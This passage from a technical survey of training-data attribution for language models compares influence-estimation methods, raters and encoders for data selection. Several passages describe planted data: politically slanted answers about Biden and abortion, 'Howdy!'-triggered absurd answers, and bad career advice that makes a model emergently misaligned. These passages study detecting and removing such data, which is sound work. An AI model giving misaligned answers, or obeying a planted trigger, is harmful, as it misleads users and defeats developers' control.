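4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, and average it over many queries.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) used this test on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. They trained on 256 subsets, each containing about 30% of the data, and used 500 queries. Their method, also called STRIDE, learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on a given subset. It then works out the influence of single examples from the effects of overlapping subsets, much as Yu and colleagues did with LASSO. Dagli and colleagues also tested a 500-million-parameter model fine-tuned on instruction datasets, including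 Alpaca and FLAN.

| Method | What it uses | Pretraining, 897M parameters | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | Compressed gradients | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.133 |
| LESS | Compressed LoRA gradients | not reported | 0.096 | 0.164 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| GTE | Similarity in meaning | 0.103 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| AirRep | Encoder trained on subset-retraining labels | 0.144 | 0.226 | 0.211 |
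| STRIDE | Adjusted activations | 0.160 | 0.243 | 0.193 |

All of these correlations are low. In pretraining, LoGra did barely better than GTE, a general-purpose text encoder that has no access to the target model. Gradient methods beat GTE more clearly in fine-tuning, but on Alpaca LoGra only matched a method that counts shared words. These results suggest that gradient-based labels are weak predictors of how a model's loss on one query would change after retraining on a very different selection of data.

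The low scores for language models probably reflect a combination of the approximations, the size of the change to the training data and the randomness of training, and the table can't show how much each contributes. The influence function describes small changes to the training data, but these subsets omit about 70% of it. Each retrained model also varies randomly, so even a perfect method would score below 1. Ilyas and Engstrom showed with their image classifier that adding up influences can work very well for small changes when the randomness is held fixed.

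LDS also measures something different from a one-step probe. Dagli and colleagues ran a second test, called a tail-patch. They trained each model for one step on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-scoring examples for a query, measured how much the query's log-probability rose, and subtracted the rise produced by random examples. Ten of the twelve results for the pretrained models were slightly negative, and the largest in either direction was 0.0125. Under their formula, a negative value means that the chosen examples helped less than random ones, although Dagli and colleagues read negative values as success. If the formula is right, the method that ranked retrained models best was no better than chance at finding examples that help in a single step. A team choosing data for its next 10,000 steps needs a test that falls between a single step and full retraining.

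Gradient scores did better at tracing examples that the model had memorised. Dagli and colleagues added 100 copies each of some benchmark mathematics problems to a fine-tuning set, and the models then solved 82–90% of these leaked problems. For 62% of the leaked problems, LoGra placed the problem's own copy among the 100 highest or 100 lowest influence scores for that problem, compared with about 1% by chance. But the sign of the scores was unreliable. For one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGra placed 15 of the copies near the top of the ranking and 12 near the bottom. A score near the bottom would mean that training on the exact problem had strongly harmed the model's ability to predict it. The scores for those 12 copies were correctly large but had the wrong sign, and the correct sign is essential for selecting data.

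### Recovering data that a model needed

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against training data that they had shown to be important by removing it. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical patterns, along with facts such as the capital of Poland. For each pattern, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences must have made the difference, apart from random variation between the runs. They then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each item came from the removed set.

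Results varied widely by pattern. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". The best result for facts was 35%. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, recovered the reflexive sentences perfectly because they always contain one of a few words. It did as well as the best influence method on one other pattern, but worse on the remaining two and on facts.

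These figures probably understate how well influence functions work, because many of the sentences counted as errors were indirectly relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the apparent errors for grammar were of this kind. The deletion experiment by Dai and colleagues also supports this reading, since removing influential sentences that did not display a pattern still lowered accuracy on that pattern.

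The results for facts are weaker. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text. LESS uses the same kind of scaling to keep short answers from dominating, so correcting one bias can introduce another. Facts are also a difficult test, because removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points, which suggests that the models relied on much more than direct statements.

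Of the three influence methods, K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar. TrackStar, which uses a different approximation of the Hessian, did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian, was consistently the weakest, and it is the closest of the three to a one-step probe. The comparison is inexact because Sindlinger and colleagues scored sentences for single queries with a finished model, while Yu and colleagues average over 1,024 reference examples and use the model still in training. Averaging should cancel some of the errors that affect individual queries. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that the Hessian can be dropped without losing accuracy.

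### Scores that change between runs

An influence score also depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the order of the data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of a 1. The first of these images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Three widely used methods, including influence functions and TRAK, selected noticeably different sets of important examples when the order of the data changed.

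Panda and colleagues argue that a single average cannot fully describe influence under such conditions. Suppose that removing one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a team that will retrain once and wants a dependable gain should remove the first example, while a team that will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

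The f-INE method treats influence as a statistical test. At many points during training, it measures how well a batch's gradient matches a query's gradient, for batches with and without a given training example. The example's influence is the distance between these two sets of measurements, expressed as the separation between two bell curves of equal width. An example that has a large effect at a few points can therefore score highly even if its average effect is close to zero.

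Panda and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a clean dataset, did the same for abortion, and fine-tuned the model three times with different random seeds. For Biden, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, against 44% for LESS and 20% for a random ranking. One planted answer, a short story about Biden's childhood that turned cynical towards the end, scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS, which averages over checkpoints. Scores from f-INE also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation relative to the mean that was 64% lower than for LESS.

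That last measure may exaggerate the instability of LESS. Dividing by the mean gives a huge value for any example whose average score is near zero, even if its rank hardly changes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement between runs, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different seeds of the same fine-tuned model. At that level of correlation, the top few examples can still differ between seeds, but larger selected groups would overlap considerably.

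Some of this variation is useful to a team in the middle of a single pretraining run. If a page matters more early in training than late, a label from the current checkpoint should reflect that. Instability is a bigger problem for someone who wants to publish a permanent score for each page or judge which documents deserve payment.

### Removing influential examples and retraining

Paulo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that influence estimates can guide decisions about data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions on other topics, ten times each. Another model rated about 45% of the answers as misaligned.

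To find the cause, they needed a query that represented misaligned behaviour in general. They took the model's own answers and weighted each by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question, so that aligned and misaligned answers counted in opposite directions. This cancelled features that all the answers shared, such as being in English. They then estimated each training example's influence on the weighted answers, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model 12 times with different starting parameters and data orders. The figures below are averages for the career advice data.

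| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that recognises harmful requests and answers. It labelled all the training examples unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked them by its confidence. Comparing this ranking with influence estimates matters for raters because WildGuard, like a text-quality classifier, judges a text without measuring anything about the target model. The influence estimates contained information missing from WildGuard's judgements.

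The advantage of influence scores over WildGuard depends on the task. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for influence scores based on EK-FAC. Filtering with either method changed the misalignment rate by a similar amount. A content classifier may be enough when the unwanted data are easy to recognise, and influence is most useful for ranking examples that all look equally bad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had calibrated WildGuard for ranking harmful examples, so a better classifier might narrow the gap on that task.

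To check whether the influence scores succeeded only because the test questions had also served as queries, Paulo and colleagues computed influence from half of the questions and tested the retrained models on all of them. The results were much the same. To look beyond the extremes, they also divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential group lowered it by about 20. The groups in between followed the predicted order fairly well.

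Models trained only on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, with the rate falling from about 95% to just under 80%. Part of the effect may therefore arise because some low-influence examples teach the task less well, and a model that learns the task less thoroughly becomes less misaligned in general. If so, the scores would still be useful for filtering, but they would partly measure how much an example teaches, whatever the subject.

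In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian, was only slightly worse than EK-FAC. This is encouraging for one-step probes, which leave out the Hessian in a similar way. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, got weak results for single queries. The results may differ because Paulo and colleagues combined hundreds of answers into one target and judged the scores by the effect of removing more than a thousand examples at once. Selecting pretraining data with a reference set shares both features, although on a much larger scale.

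## Training a BERT-style regressor on the labels

Yu and colleagues train their rater by ordinary regression, fine-tuning all of BERT-base and the added output layer to predict the labels.

### One page through the rater

The invented short story from the table of labels had a normalised label of 1.31. We assume it is 1,024 tokens long, like all the pages in the experiment. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the calculation for this story goes as follows.

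1. Split the page into two chunks of 512 tokens.
2. Run BERT on each chunk separately. For every token, the last layer outputs 768 numbers, called the token's hidden state.
3. Average the hidden states over both chunks. The result, h, is one list of 768 numbers for the whole page.
4. Multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of a learned list of weights, w, and add up the products. The total, w·h, is the predicted label.
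5. Square the difference between the prediction and the true label. Training changes w and BERT's own parameters so as to reduce the average of these squares, the mean squared error.

If the vectors had three numbers instead of 768, the first half of the story might average (0.2, −0.4, 1.2) and the second half (0.6, 0, 0.2). Their mean, h, is (0.4, −0.2, 0.7). If w is (1, 0.5, 1), the prediction is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.0. With a label of 1.31, the squared error is (1.31 − 1.0)² ≈ 0.10.

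The two halves would score 1.2 and 0.8 on their own, and the page's score is their average. This always holds because the last step only multiplies and adds. BERT relates words within each half, but no part of the rater relates one half to the other. If a page poses a problem in its first half and solves it in the second, the score doesn't reflect the connection, although the target model trains on the whole page and could learn from it. Averaging also means that one excellent paragraph in a dull page has little effect on the score.

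### The training recipe

Yu and colleagues train the rater for the first time after 10,000 steps of pretraining and update it every 10,000 steps from then on.

| Setting | First rater | Each later update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pages | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Pages held out for testing | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Starting point | Pretrained BERT | Previous rater |
| Passes over the training labels | 5 | 5 |
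| Pages per batch | 256 | 256 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Resulting parameter updates | about 1,400 | about 350 |

In the experiment with the billion-parameter model, training the rater took about 0.1% of all the compute, while making the labels took 4.1%. A team that already has its labels can therefore try several rater designs with almost no extra compute.

### What changes the accuracy

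The rater's Spearman correlation is about 0.7 at 40,000 steps. If this is treated as an ordinary correlation, the rater's squared error is about half what it would be if it predicted the average label for every page (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). With 2,000 held-out pages, the random choice of test pages changes the correlation by only about 0.01, so fairly small differences between raters are measurable.

When Yu and colleagues increased the number of labels from 1,000 to 80,000 at the 40,000-step checkpoint, the correlation rose from roughly 0.55 to 0.70. Making 1,000 labels takes about 40 minutes on one GPU, and making 80,000 takes 56 hours. Even the smallest set therefore produced a usable rater, and the many extra hours of labelling brought a fairly modest improvement.

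Starting from the rater trained at 30,000 steps required less than half as many labels as starting from pretrained BERT. Much of what makes a page useful presumably stays the same between checkpoints, so the rater only has to learn what has changed. This is why 20,000 labels are enough for the later updates.

Larger encoders are more accurate up to a point. The correlation ranged from roughly 0.55 to 0.70 across versions of BERT with about 5 million to 300 million parameters, and the gains levelled off at BERT-large, which is about three times the size of BERT-base. Yu and colleagues suggest that the largest model may have learned all it could from the available labels with this training method. A larger encoder also takes more compute to run on every page in the pool, so BERT-base is a reasonable compromise.

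The reference set matters too. The next comparison used the 410-million-parameter model at 50,000 steps.

| Reference set | Standard deviation of labels | Pages with positive labels | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.114 | 46% | 0.50 |
| FLAN | 0.110 | 18% | 0.42 |
| ARC-E, answer written out | 0.085 | 28% | 0.39 |
| ARC-E, multiple choice | 0.068 | 15% | 0.35 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that labels with a wider spread are easier to learn because they give the rater more varied signals, but this can only be part of the explanation. If the part of the label that cannot be predicted from the text were the same size in every row, the wider spread would raise the correlation from 0.35 in the bottom row to about 0.83 in the top row. The top row's correlation is only 0.50, so the unpredictable part must be larger there too. Four reference sets that differ in many other ways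 are also weak evidence for a general rule.

The LAMBADA result of 0.50 is well below the 0.7 at 40,000 steps. The raters in this comparison may have had fewer labels or a different starting point, but the gap suggests that 0.7 is a good result for this method and perhaps not typical. In the table, only 15% of pages have positive labels for ARC-E in multiple-choice form, so a team that keeps the best fifth of the pool must include some pages with negative labels, however accurate its rater is.

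### Same correlation, different choices

A correlation over the whole pool does not show where in the ranking the mistakes are. Suppose ten pages have true ranks 1 to 10 and two raters rank them as follows.

| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Rater B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

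Two raters each rank ten pages. Rater A reverses the order of the worst five, and rater B reverses the order of the best five. Either way, the squared rank differences are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which add up to 40, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 40/990 ≈ 0.76. A team that keeps two pages gets the best two with rater A but the fourth and fifth best with rater B.

Real mistakes are spread more evenly, so a moderate correlation is enough when the cut-off keeps many pages. If labels and predictions both follow bell curves, the share of good choices depends only on the correlation between them and on how many pages the team keeps.

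| Correlation | Keep 20%: share truly in the best 20% | Keep 20%: share truly in the better half | Keep 0.1%: share truly in the best 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56% | 90% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 78% | 5% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |

At a correlation of 0.7, nearly half of the chosen fifth should have been left out, but most of those pages only just missed the cut. The chosen pages have an average label about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.4 for a perfect choice. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on the rater's choices did nearly as well as one trained on pages chosen using the labels. In slides, they describe the rater as approximating its labels "(almost) losslessly", which fits that finding but is too strong for single pages.

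Of the 0.1% of pages that the regressor scores highest, five out of six are not in the true top 0.1%. The chosen pages would still be far better than average, at about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so these errors need not worry a team that only wants a small set of good pages. They matter when someone wants to identify the most influential pages, for example to inspect them or to pay their owners.

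The bell-curve calculation probably overestimates the rater's performance on the top 0.1% of pages. A random sample of 80,000 pages contains about 80 of them, and about 8 of those go into the held-out set. A later update has about 18 such pages for training and 2 for testing. With so few examples, the rater is unlikely to learn what distinguishes these pages, and the team can barely measure whether it has.

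A separate measure for the top of the ranking would help where there are enough examples. Heo and colleagues reported NDCG@20 alongside Spearman when comparing compressed influence scores with uncompressed ones. NDCG@20 is calculated from the 20 examples with the highest approximate scores. Each one that belongs to the true top 20 earns credit, with more credit near the top of the list, and the total is divided by the credit for a perfect list. With a list of two pages instead of 20, rater A would score 1 and rater B would score 0.

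The team can also collect more labels where they are most informative. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) uses the current rater to score a larger pool, labels texts drawn from those with very low or very high predictions, and trains the rater again. It repeats this until the rater's accuracy stops improving. The method rates pairs of texts, but the same procedure would work for single pages. In the bell-curve example, when a rater with a correlation of 0.7 places pages in the top 0.1%, 16% of them belong there, which is 160 times the share in a random sample. The team should still test the rater on randomly chosen pages, since a correlation measured on extreme ones would not describe the pool.

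### Squared error or a ranking loss

Selection depends mainly on the order of the examples, but squared error penalises the rater for getting the size of a label wrong even when the order is right. Training directly on Spearman correlation would avoid this, but ordinary gradient methods can't do it. A tiny change in one prediction usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Kachler and colleagues use substitutes that do have gradients. One loss is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between predicted and true influence across a batch. It ignores the scale of the predictions and any constant added to them. The researchers also use a softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of a score z is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.25, they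 get about 98%, 2% and almost nothing. When the temperature is low, a loss on these shares therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring examples, which is what rater B in the table above would need.

Kachler and colleagues also fill part of each batch with examples of high true influence, so that the rater gets enough of the important cases. This is riskier with squared error. If two similar pages about forklifts have labels of 0 and 2, the best prediction for both is 1, but keeping only the page labeled 2 would teach the rater to predict 2. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* avoids this bias by choosing pages by their predicted score, which depends only on the text and would be the same for both pages.

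Squared error has a practical advantage for pretraining because it trains the rater to match the scale of the labels. Yu and colleagues choose pages by a weighted random draw, and the weights depend on the size of the predictions as well as their order. A rater trained only to rank could order pages correctly with scores on any scale, so Yu and colleagues would have to adjust the draw to match. They report no test of a ranking loss on their labels, so it is unclear how much accuracy a ranking loss would add.

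### ALinFiK: a classifier in place of a regressor

*ALinFiK* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains the same BERT-base model on the simpler task of predicting whether an example belongs in the top 10%. The model is meant for a broker that scores data before a sale, so that developers can buy the most useful examples and providers are paid in proportion to the value of their data.

Their influence label, called LinFiK, is the average product of the example's gradient with the gradients of the reference examples:

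LinFiK(x) = average over reference examples y of ∇L(x)·∇L(y)

A one-step probe measures roughly this in plain gradient descent, apart from the constant learning rate. Pan and colleagues compress the gradients first, but their formula does not scale them to equal length. Short answers with large gradients may therefore get inflated labels, the problem that Xia and colleagues found with LESS.

Pan and colleagues label a random sample, convert the labels to 1 for the top tenth and 0 for the rest, and train BERT to output a score between 0 and 1. Converting the labels makes the task easier and stops a few extreme values from dominating the training. But it discards all differences within the top tenth, so the best example in the sample gets the same label as one that barely qualifies. This makes the rater a poor choice for selecting the top 0.1% of examples.

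For their main test, Pan and colleagues added 5,000 examples to the 52,000 in Alpaca. Each new instruction began with "Howdy!", and each answer was absurd science fiction. They used 100 more such examples as the reference set, so a good rater should give the planted examples high scores. They labelled 5,000 examples, scored all 57,000, and counted how many of the top 5,000 were planted.

| Target model | RapidIn (compressed gradients for every example) | ALinFiK |
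|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 3,142 | 3,310 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3,272 | 3,564 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 2,967 | 3,035 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | ran out of memory | 3,753 |

Random selection found 439 planted examples, and the word-matching method BM25 found 575. The rater did slightly better than RapidIn, the gradient method that supplied its compression technique. This may be because a small model trained on noisy labels averages out some of the noise, as Covert and colleagues showed for other measurements that take a lot of compute. However, the advantage is small, and the rater's own results varied by 80 to 150 planted examples between experiments. In a separate experiment with the same number of labels, it found 3,389 for Qwen2 and 3,414 for the smaller Llama.

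This is an easy test for a rater. A search for "Howdy!" would have found all 5,000 planted examples, and they make up about 9% of the data, which almost matches the 10% that a top-10% classifier looks for. The results with different numbers of labels also suggest that the task is simple. With Qwen2, 100 labels were enough to find 1,353 planted examples and 500 labels to find 3,024, while increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 8,000 made no difference. Yu and colleagues' raters kept improving with far larger sets of labels, presumably because an example's usefulness for LAMBADA doesn't depend on a single word.

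Pan and colleagues then trained models on the selected examples. With ALinFiK's selection, most models wrote science fiction for at least 90% of new "Howdy!" prompts after 6 passes over the data, compared with 35 passes for the random selection. The gain comes almost entirely from the number of planted examples. ALinFiK's selection contained 3,310, giving about 20,000 exposures in 6 passes, while the random selection contained 439, giving about 15,000 exposures in 35 passes.

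In their other test, which has no planted word, they removed the 10% of a small Wikipedia dataset that each method ranked highest, retrained the 1-billion-parameter Llama five times, and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Average perplexity was 19.660 with all the data, 19.679 after removing a random tenth, 19.715 with RapidIn and 19.717 with ALinFiK. Removing the rater's choices raised perplexity three times as much as removing random text, which suggests that the rater had learned something real, though the increase was only about 0.3%. The difference between ALinFiK and RapidIn is too small to be meaningful. Pan and colleagues give no Spearman correlation for either test, so we cannot compare their rater's accuracy directly with the 0.7 reported for pretraining data.

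The rater's listed running time is 0.2 hours and its listed GPU memory is 1.8 gigabytes for all four target models. An 8-billion-parameter model does not fit into 1.8 gigabytes, so these figures must leave out the computation of the labels. RapidIn took 22.7 hours to process all 57,000 examples with Gemma. At that rate, gradients for 5,000 examples would take about two hours, ten times the rater's listed running time.

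### Fine-tuned or frozen encoder

Yu and colleagues fine-tune all of BERT. A team could instead freeze BERT and train only w, which has 768 numbers, so it would have to encode each page only once. Storing the averaged hidden states at two bytes per number takes about 1.5 kilobytes per page, or 39 gigabytes for a pool of 25.6 million pages. Whenever new labels changed w, the team could rescore the pool in minutes. This is tempting because, in the billion-parameter experiment, running the rater over the pool took more compute than making the labels.

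The saving disappears if each stage draws on fresh candidates, as theirs did. A frozen encoder is also likely to be less accurate. BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words, and there is no particular reason a weighted sum of the numbers it produces should separate helpful pages from useless ones. Starting from the previous rater helped, which is indirect evidence for fine-tuning because it shows that training on influence labels leaves something in the network that is still useful 10,000 steps later. However, some of that could be in w rather than in the encoder.

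### What the rater's input leaves out

BERT's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, differs from the target model's. Yu and colleagues found that the average page was almost the same length under both, so two chunks are usually enough. But a page of code or of a language that BERT's tokenizer breaks into many small pieces could be well over 1,024 BERT tokens long, and the rater would need a third chunk to cover all of it.

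The tokenizer also discards capitalization, line breaks and indentation. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, yuzc19 lists the rater as *bert-base-uncased-data-influence-model-lambada*. "Uncased" means that the tokenizer converts all text to lower case, so "US" and "us" become the same input. Losing the layout probably matters little for ordinary prose, but for computer code or a page of short menu items, the layout may be a good clue to how useful the text is.

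Even a perfect tokenizer would not show what the target model has already learned. Like the forklift page, a Wikipedia passage about a Michigan football player changed rank though its text did not. It had the second-highest influence in the sample at 20,000 steps but ranked about 23,000th at 30,000. Part of that fall is expected, because a page picked for its extreme rank at one checkpoint will usually have a less extreme rank at the next.

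New labels correct the rater's general preferences for kinds of page. If the model has learned enough about football, labels on a few hundred sports pages can lower the rater's scores for sports pages in general. But the rater cannot use these labels to distinguish a page whose facts appeared many times in the model's training data from a similar page whose facts never appeared. It gives both pages about the same score, so the difference between their true labels remains as error. More labels or a larger encoder would not remove this error, which may be one reason why accuracy levelled off at BERT-large.

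A rater could take the target model's current loss on a page as an extra input. This would supply some of the missing information, since a very low loss suggests that the model has little left to learn from the page. However, the target model would then have to run a forward pass on every candidate. For 25.6 million pages and the billion-parameter model, that would take about 256 GPU-hours, more than the training stage itself.

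## Encoders that predict influence on a chosen query

A rater trained for a fixed reference set gives each training example one score, so it cannot show which examples caused a particular behaviour. If a chatbot insults a user who asks about cooking and later names the wrong birthplace for a chemist, different examples probably caused the insult and the error, but the rater ranks the data the same way for both. Developers also rarely know in advance which answers they will want to trace.

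Gradient methods can rank the data separately for each query, but they are slow. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to rank 100,000 documents for one prompt, using EK-FAC on a model with 1 billion parameters. A team could train a new rater for every query, but each rater would need its own labels. It could also train one model that processes a query and an example together, which takes k × n passes for k queries and n examples. An influence encoder needs only k + n passes, because it processes each text separately.

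### Two embeddings and a dot product

An influence encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Its use has three steps.

1. Run the encoder once on every example in the pool and store the embeddings.
2. When a query arrives, run the encoder on the query.
3. Multiply the query's embedding by each stored embedding, entry by entry, and add up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the predicted influence.

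Suppose two training examples have embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). For a query with embedding (1, 0), the first example scores 0.9 and the second 0.2. For a query with embedding (0, 1), they score 0.1 and 0.8, so their order reverses even though their stored embeddings have not changed.

Yu, Das and Xiong's rater also ends in a dot product, w·h, where h represents the page and w is a learned list of numbers that is the same for every page. In effect, w represents the reference set. An influence encoder replaces w with an embedding of the query, so it can handle a new query without retraining.

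Apart from its sign, the influence function is also a dot product of two long vectors, H^(−1/2)∇L(query) and H^(−1/2)∇L(x), each with one entry per parameter. The encoder has to find short vectors whose dot products rank the training examples in nearly the same order.

Once the embeddings exist, comparing a query with 25.6 million pages takes less arithmetic than running BERT-base on a single page of 1,024 tokens. The embeddings fill about 26 gigabytes, with 512 numbers per page at two bytes each.

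### Influcoder: learning from gradients

Kachler and colleagues train their encoder, Influcoder, to reproduce the cosine between two gradients of the target model, which, as in LESS, compares the gradients' directions. In the main experiment, the target model is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They compute gradients for the answer only, with respect to the LoRA parameters, and compress each one to 65,536 numbers by random projection. On a smaller model, compression to that size preserved the average ranking of the pool almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

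The training set has 3,000 pool examples and 1,500 queries. Pairing every pool example with every query yields 4.5 million of these labels from 4,500 gradients. A one-step probe, by contrast, yields one label for each reference set.

The training loss has two parts. Let P be the predicted influences for all the pairs in a batch and T the true ones. The first part is

L_Pearson = 1 − cov(P, T) / (std(P) × std(T))

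where cov is the covariance and std the standard deviation. It stands in for the Spearman correlation and aligns the whole batch at once, but it gives no special weight to the top of the ranking, which matters most to someone looking for causes. The second part supplies that weight. For each query, a softmax turns the true influences of the pool examples into shares tᵢ and the predicted influences into shares pᵢ. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, averaged over the queries:

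L_KL = average over queries of Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose three examples have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax temperature is 1. The Pearson loss is 0.5 whether an encoder swaps the top two scores or the bottom two. The KL loss is 0.42 for swapping the top two and 0.15 for swapping the bottom two. Kachler and colleagues weight the two losses equally, though other weightings worked about as well.

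The encoder was tested on ranking 800 instruction-tuning examples by their influence on 800 reasoning questions. An encoder with 68 million parameters was 35 times as fast as LoGra, a method based on compressed gradients, when LoGra used the target model, and 18 times as fast when LoGra used a proxy model with 1.7 billion parameters. Based on operation counts alone, the encoder should have been more than 100 times as fast as LoGra with the target model. The speedup may have been smaller because small networks often leave much of a GPU idle.

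With 300 training samples, the encoder already ranked the pool more accurately than any of the methods run on proxy models. In a repeat with a different target model and dataset, its Spearman correlation with the gradient labels was 0.60, but its accuracy fell sharply on a kind of text missing from its training data.

These correlations provide little evidence about single queries, because Kachler and colleagues average each example's influence over all 800 questions before they compare rankings. The test therefore checks one number per example, which an ordinary rater could also predict. The evidence about individual behaviours comes from two other tests, which use a 1-billion-parameter target model, Pythia-1B, and a larger encoder with 400 million parameters.

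In the toxicity test, each method had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000 conversations, given ten toxic samples as queries. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the toxic examples come first and below 0.01 on average for a random order. In the factual test, for each of 66 facts, each method had to find the examples that express the fact among 5,473 candidates. Recall@50 is the share of those examples in the top 50.

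| Method | What it compares | Toxicity, AUPRC | Time (s) | Facts, Recall@50 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | LoRA gradients | 0.659 | 4,801 | 0.499 | 2,607 |
| Gradient similarity | Gradients | 0.631 | 1,373 | 0.493 | 889 |
| DataInf | Gradients, with an approximate Hessian | 0.152 | 5,037 | 0.472 | 6,439 |
| Influcoder, with setup | Trained embeddings | 0.646 | 373 | 0.460 | 469 |
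| Untrained encoder | Embeddings | 0.544 | 126 | 0.279 | 8 |
| RepSim | The target model's activations | 0.404 | 230 | 0.376 | 67 |
| BM25 | Words | 0.292 | not reported | 0.349 | not reported |

Influcoder came close to LESS on both tests. Including the time for labels and training, it was 13 times as fast on toxicity and almost six times as fast on facts. With only 66 toxic examples, the gap between 0.646 and 0.659 is too small to matter. The gap was larger in a second version of the toxicity pool, at 0.714 against 0.758. Setup took most of Influcoder's time in the factual test, and scoring the whole pool then took under seven seconds, so its speed advantage grows with the size of the pool.

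The toxicity test measures whether a method finds toxic text, which is not quite the same as finding the text that made a model toxic. To connect the two, Kachler and colleagues rely on earlier work in which models retrained without the toxic examples behaved better. The encoder's training data also included collections of toxic prompts and ordinary conversations, so the encoder could have learned to tell them apart. The comparison doesn't include a dedicated classifier such as WildGuard, which would be an obvious competitor.

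### AirRep: learning from retraining

A gradient label is an estimate, so an encoder trained on it also learns its errors. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) train their encoder, AirRep, on the measured results of fine-tuning instead of gradients. AirRep starts from GTE-Small, a text-similarity model with 30 million parameters, and outputs 384 numbers per text.

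To make the labels, they set aside 10,000 examples as queries and draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples each from a separate pool of 100,000. They fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset and record its loss on every query. They repeat this 100 times with new data, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuning runs of about 63 steps each. For every query, they subtract the average loss over the 100 models from each model's loss, divide by the variance and reverse the sign, so that a high label r means that the subset helped.

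These labels describe whole subsets, so the encoder has to work out what each example contributed. The simplest way to combine the examples would be to average their embeddings. But most of the 1,000 examples in a subset have nothing to do with a given query, and an average would bury the few that matter. Sun and colleagues use attention pooling, which gives more weight to examples with strong predicted effects. Let e(x) be the query's embedding and e(zᵢ) the embedding of the i-th example in the subset S. The predicted score is

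f(x, S) = Σᵢ αᵢ e(x)·e(zᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(|e(x)·e(zᵢ)|) / Σⱼ exp(|e(x)·e(zⱼ)|)

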